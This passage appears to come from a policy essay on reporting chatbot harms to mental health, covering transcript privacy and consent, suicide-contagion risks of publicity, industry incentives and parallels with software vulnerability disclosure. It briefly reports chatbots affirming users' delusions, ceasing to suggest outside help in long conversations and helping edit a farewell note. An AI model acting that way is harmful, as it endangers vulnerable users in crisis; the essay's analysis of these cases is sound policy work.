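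The company nevertheless planned to auction the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). A court had appointed a monitor to review the sale (the department's *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026), but Oregon's attorney general objected that nothing obliged the buyer to protect the data. A public body that collected transcripts could also lose its funding or close, so its rules would have to forbid any sale and require it to delete the transcripts if it closed.

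Developers can face lawsuits whether or not they read conversations. The Tumbler Ridge families argue that OpenAI did too little about what it had seen. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer could reduce this conflict by telling users plainly who may read a flagged conversation and why, and by keeping reviews of cases that someone has reported separate from routine searches of everyone's chats.

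Consent is simplest when the user has recovered. Once she is well, Nora could decide whether the developer may use her transcript to fix its own chatbot, share it with researchers or publish parts of it. The developer should ask about each use separately, because someone might agree to the first and refuse the third. Her sister's agreement would not be enough, since Nora may have written about her sister.

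The request by Sophie Rottenberg's mother for research access is hard to decide because her daughter has died and can't say whether she agrees. Parents and a surviving partner may also disagree. A reasonable rule would be to follow any wish the user had expressed and otherwise let the legal representative decide, with confidential research allowed by default and publication only in exceptional cases. US health privacy law protects medical records for 50 years after death, but it generally doesn't apply to a chatbot company.

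Removing names is often not enough to hide a user's identity, as in Nora's case. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local services and people who shared her surname. A chatbot transcript contains far more than a list of searches. Redaction would have to cover places, employers, unusual events and other people's secrets, which might remove much of the context a psychiatrist needs.

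Restricted access avoids some of this loss, because researchers can study full records that never leave a secure system. In England, OpenSAFELY lets researchers write their analysis using dummy data, then runs it on real patients' records and gives them only the totals. This suits questions such as how often a model affirms a delusion after 500 messages. Other questions require someone to read the conversations. The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health is a working precedent for such detailed study. Since the 1990s, it has investigated patients' suicides by collecting details from their clinicians, which it has legal permission to do without the families' consent, and it publishes only grouped findings.

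### Publicity and suicide

A public record of a suicide, unlike one of a software fault, could also lead to more suicides. Some people in crisis identify with a person who has died, and detailed coverage can make suicide seem more available or more understandable to them. In a 2020 BMJ paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the best available studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage included the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. About 4,000 people a month die by suicide in the United States, so a 13% rise lasting a month would mean roughly 500 more deaths.

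The same review found no clear link between suicides and general news coverage of the subject. The people in chatbot cases were not celebrities before they died, and few people in crisis browse incident databases, so a dry database entry is probably much less dangerous than a front-page story. Entries that quote a teenager's last conversation are riskier, and a young reader in a similar position could find them through a search engine.

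Careful reporting seems to help prevent suicide. After journalists in Vienna adopted guidelines in 1987, suicides and attempts on the city's underground fell by around 80% within months. The numbers were small and other things may have changed, but the fall was large and lasting. In an earlier Austrian study, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found that suicides fell after articles about people who had got through a suicidal crisis, although the correlation can't prove that the articles caused the fall.

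The World Health Organization's guidelines advise journalists to leave out the method, the location and any suicide note, to avoid attributing a death to a single cause, and to tell readers where to get help. A public database could follow them without losing much that engineers need. An entry could state that the model stopped suggesting outside help after about 200 messages, and that it helped edit a farewell note in one conversation. The entry would not need to quote the note. If a safeguard failed for one particular method, the developer and its competitors could get that necessary detail from a restricted version of the record.

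The advice against blaming a death on a single cause also suits chatbot cases, because nobody has established how much a chatbot contributed to most of these deaths. An entry headed "Chatbot kills teenager" would be less accurate and more dangerous than one that describes the model's behaviour and lists the other known factors. However, the guidelines do not justify withholding a warning that safeguards weaken in long conversations, because it gives a person in crisis nothing to imitate.

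### Looking worse than competitors

The first company to count cases of distress among its users will probably look like the most dangerous one. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates led to headlines about a million people discussing suicide with ChatGPT every week. A competitor that had never searched its conversations for distress got no such headlines, though its users may have been in just as much danger.

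Requiring every company to report would remove the penalty for volunteering, provided that they all reported on the same date and in the same format. They would also need to publish their number of users alongside the counts, or the largest company would look worst because of its size. Outside testing, such as Transluce's simulated crises, also avoids singling out companies that volunteer, but it can't replace reports about real people.

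Reports of psychological harm also have nowhere obvious to go, because no coordinator has taken them on. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and colleagues proposed has not been set up. Giving the job to many bodies would also cause problems. Wei and Heim report that 22 US agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. One national body that passed reports to the states would avoid this duplication, and an existing public health agency could probably fill that role with help from a few engineers.

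Developers might also fear that admitting an effect on users' mental health would lead the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate their chatbots as medical devices. This fear seems exaggerated, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, and a report that a chatbot worsened a delusion is not a claim that it treats delusions. The agency could settle the matter by announcing that it won't treat a safety report as evidence of intended use.

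### What persuaded software makers

In the 1990s many software makers ignored reports of vulnerabilities or threatened the people who sent them, so researchers began to publish the details on public mailing lists. Attackers could then use the flaws immediately, and customers complained to the makers. Ashish Arora and colleagues later found that public disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

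Attacks on customers also persuaded Microsoft to take security more seriously. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda infected hundreds of thousands of computers running its software. The following January Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features, and in 2003 Microsoft started releasing patches on a fixed day each month. Its customers included banks and governments, which could threaten to buy something else.

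Software makers could also admit to vulnerabilities with little legal risk. Their licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and US courts seldom let customers sue for negligence when a defect has cost them only money. A disclaimer is much weaker protection when somebody has died, so AI developers would take a greater legal risk by being as open as software companies. This difference is the best argument for a narrow reporting privilege.

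Litigation has been one of the few pressures on developers that seem to work, which is a reason not to shield them from lawsuits. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine family's suit, and Character.AI presented new safety features in response to Megan Garcia's. The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused these changes, some of which the companies may have been planning anyway. But researchers who publish a chatbot's flaws put less pressure on developers than those who published software flaws in the 1990s, because no attack follows and a developer can reply that the conversation was unusual.

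Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure. A school district, employer or health service that buys thousands of chatbot accounts could require the developer to accept reports of harm, answer them by a deadline and disclose serious incidents. Companion apps mostly sell to individuals, who can't negotiate such terms, so for those products the pressure would have to come from legislators and courts.
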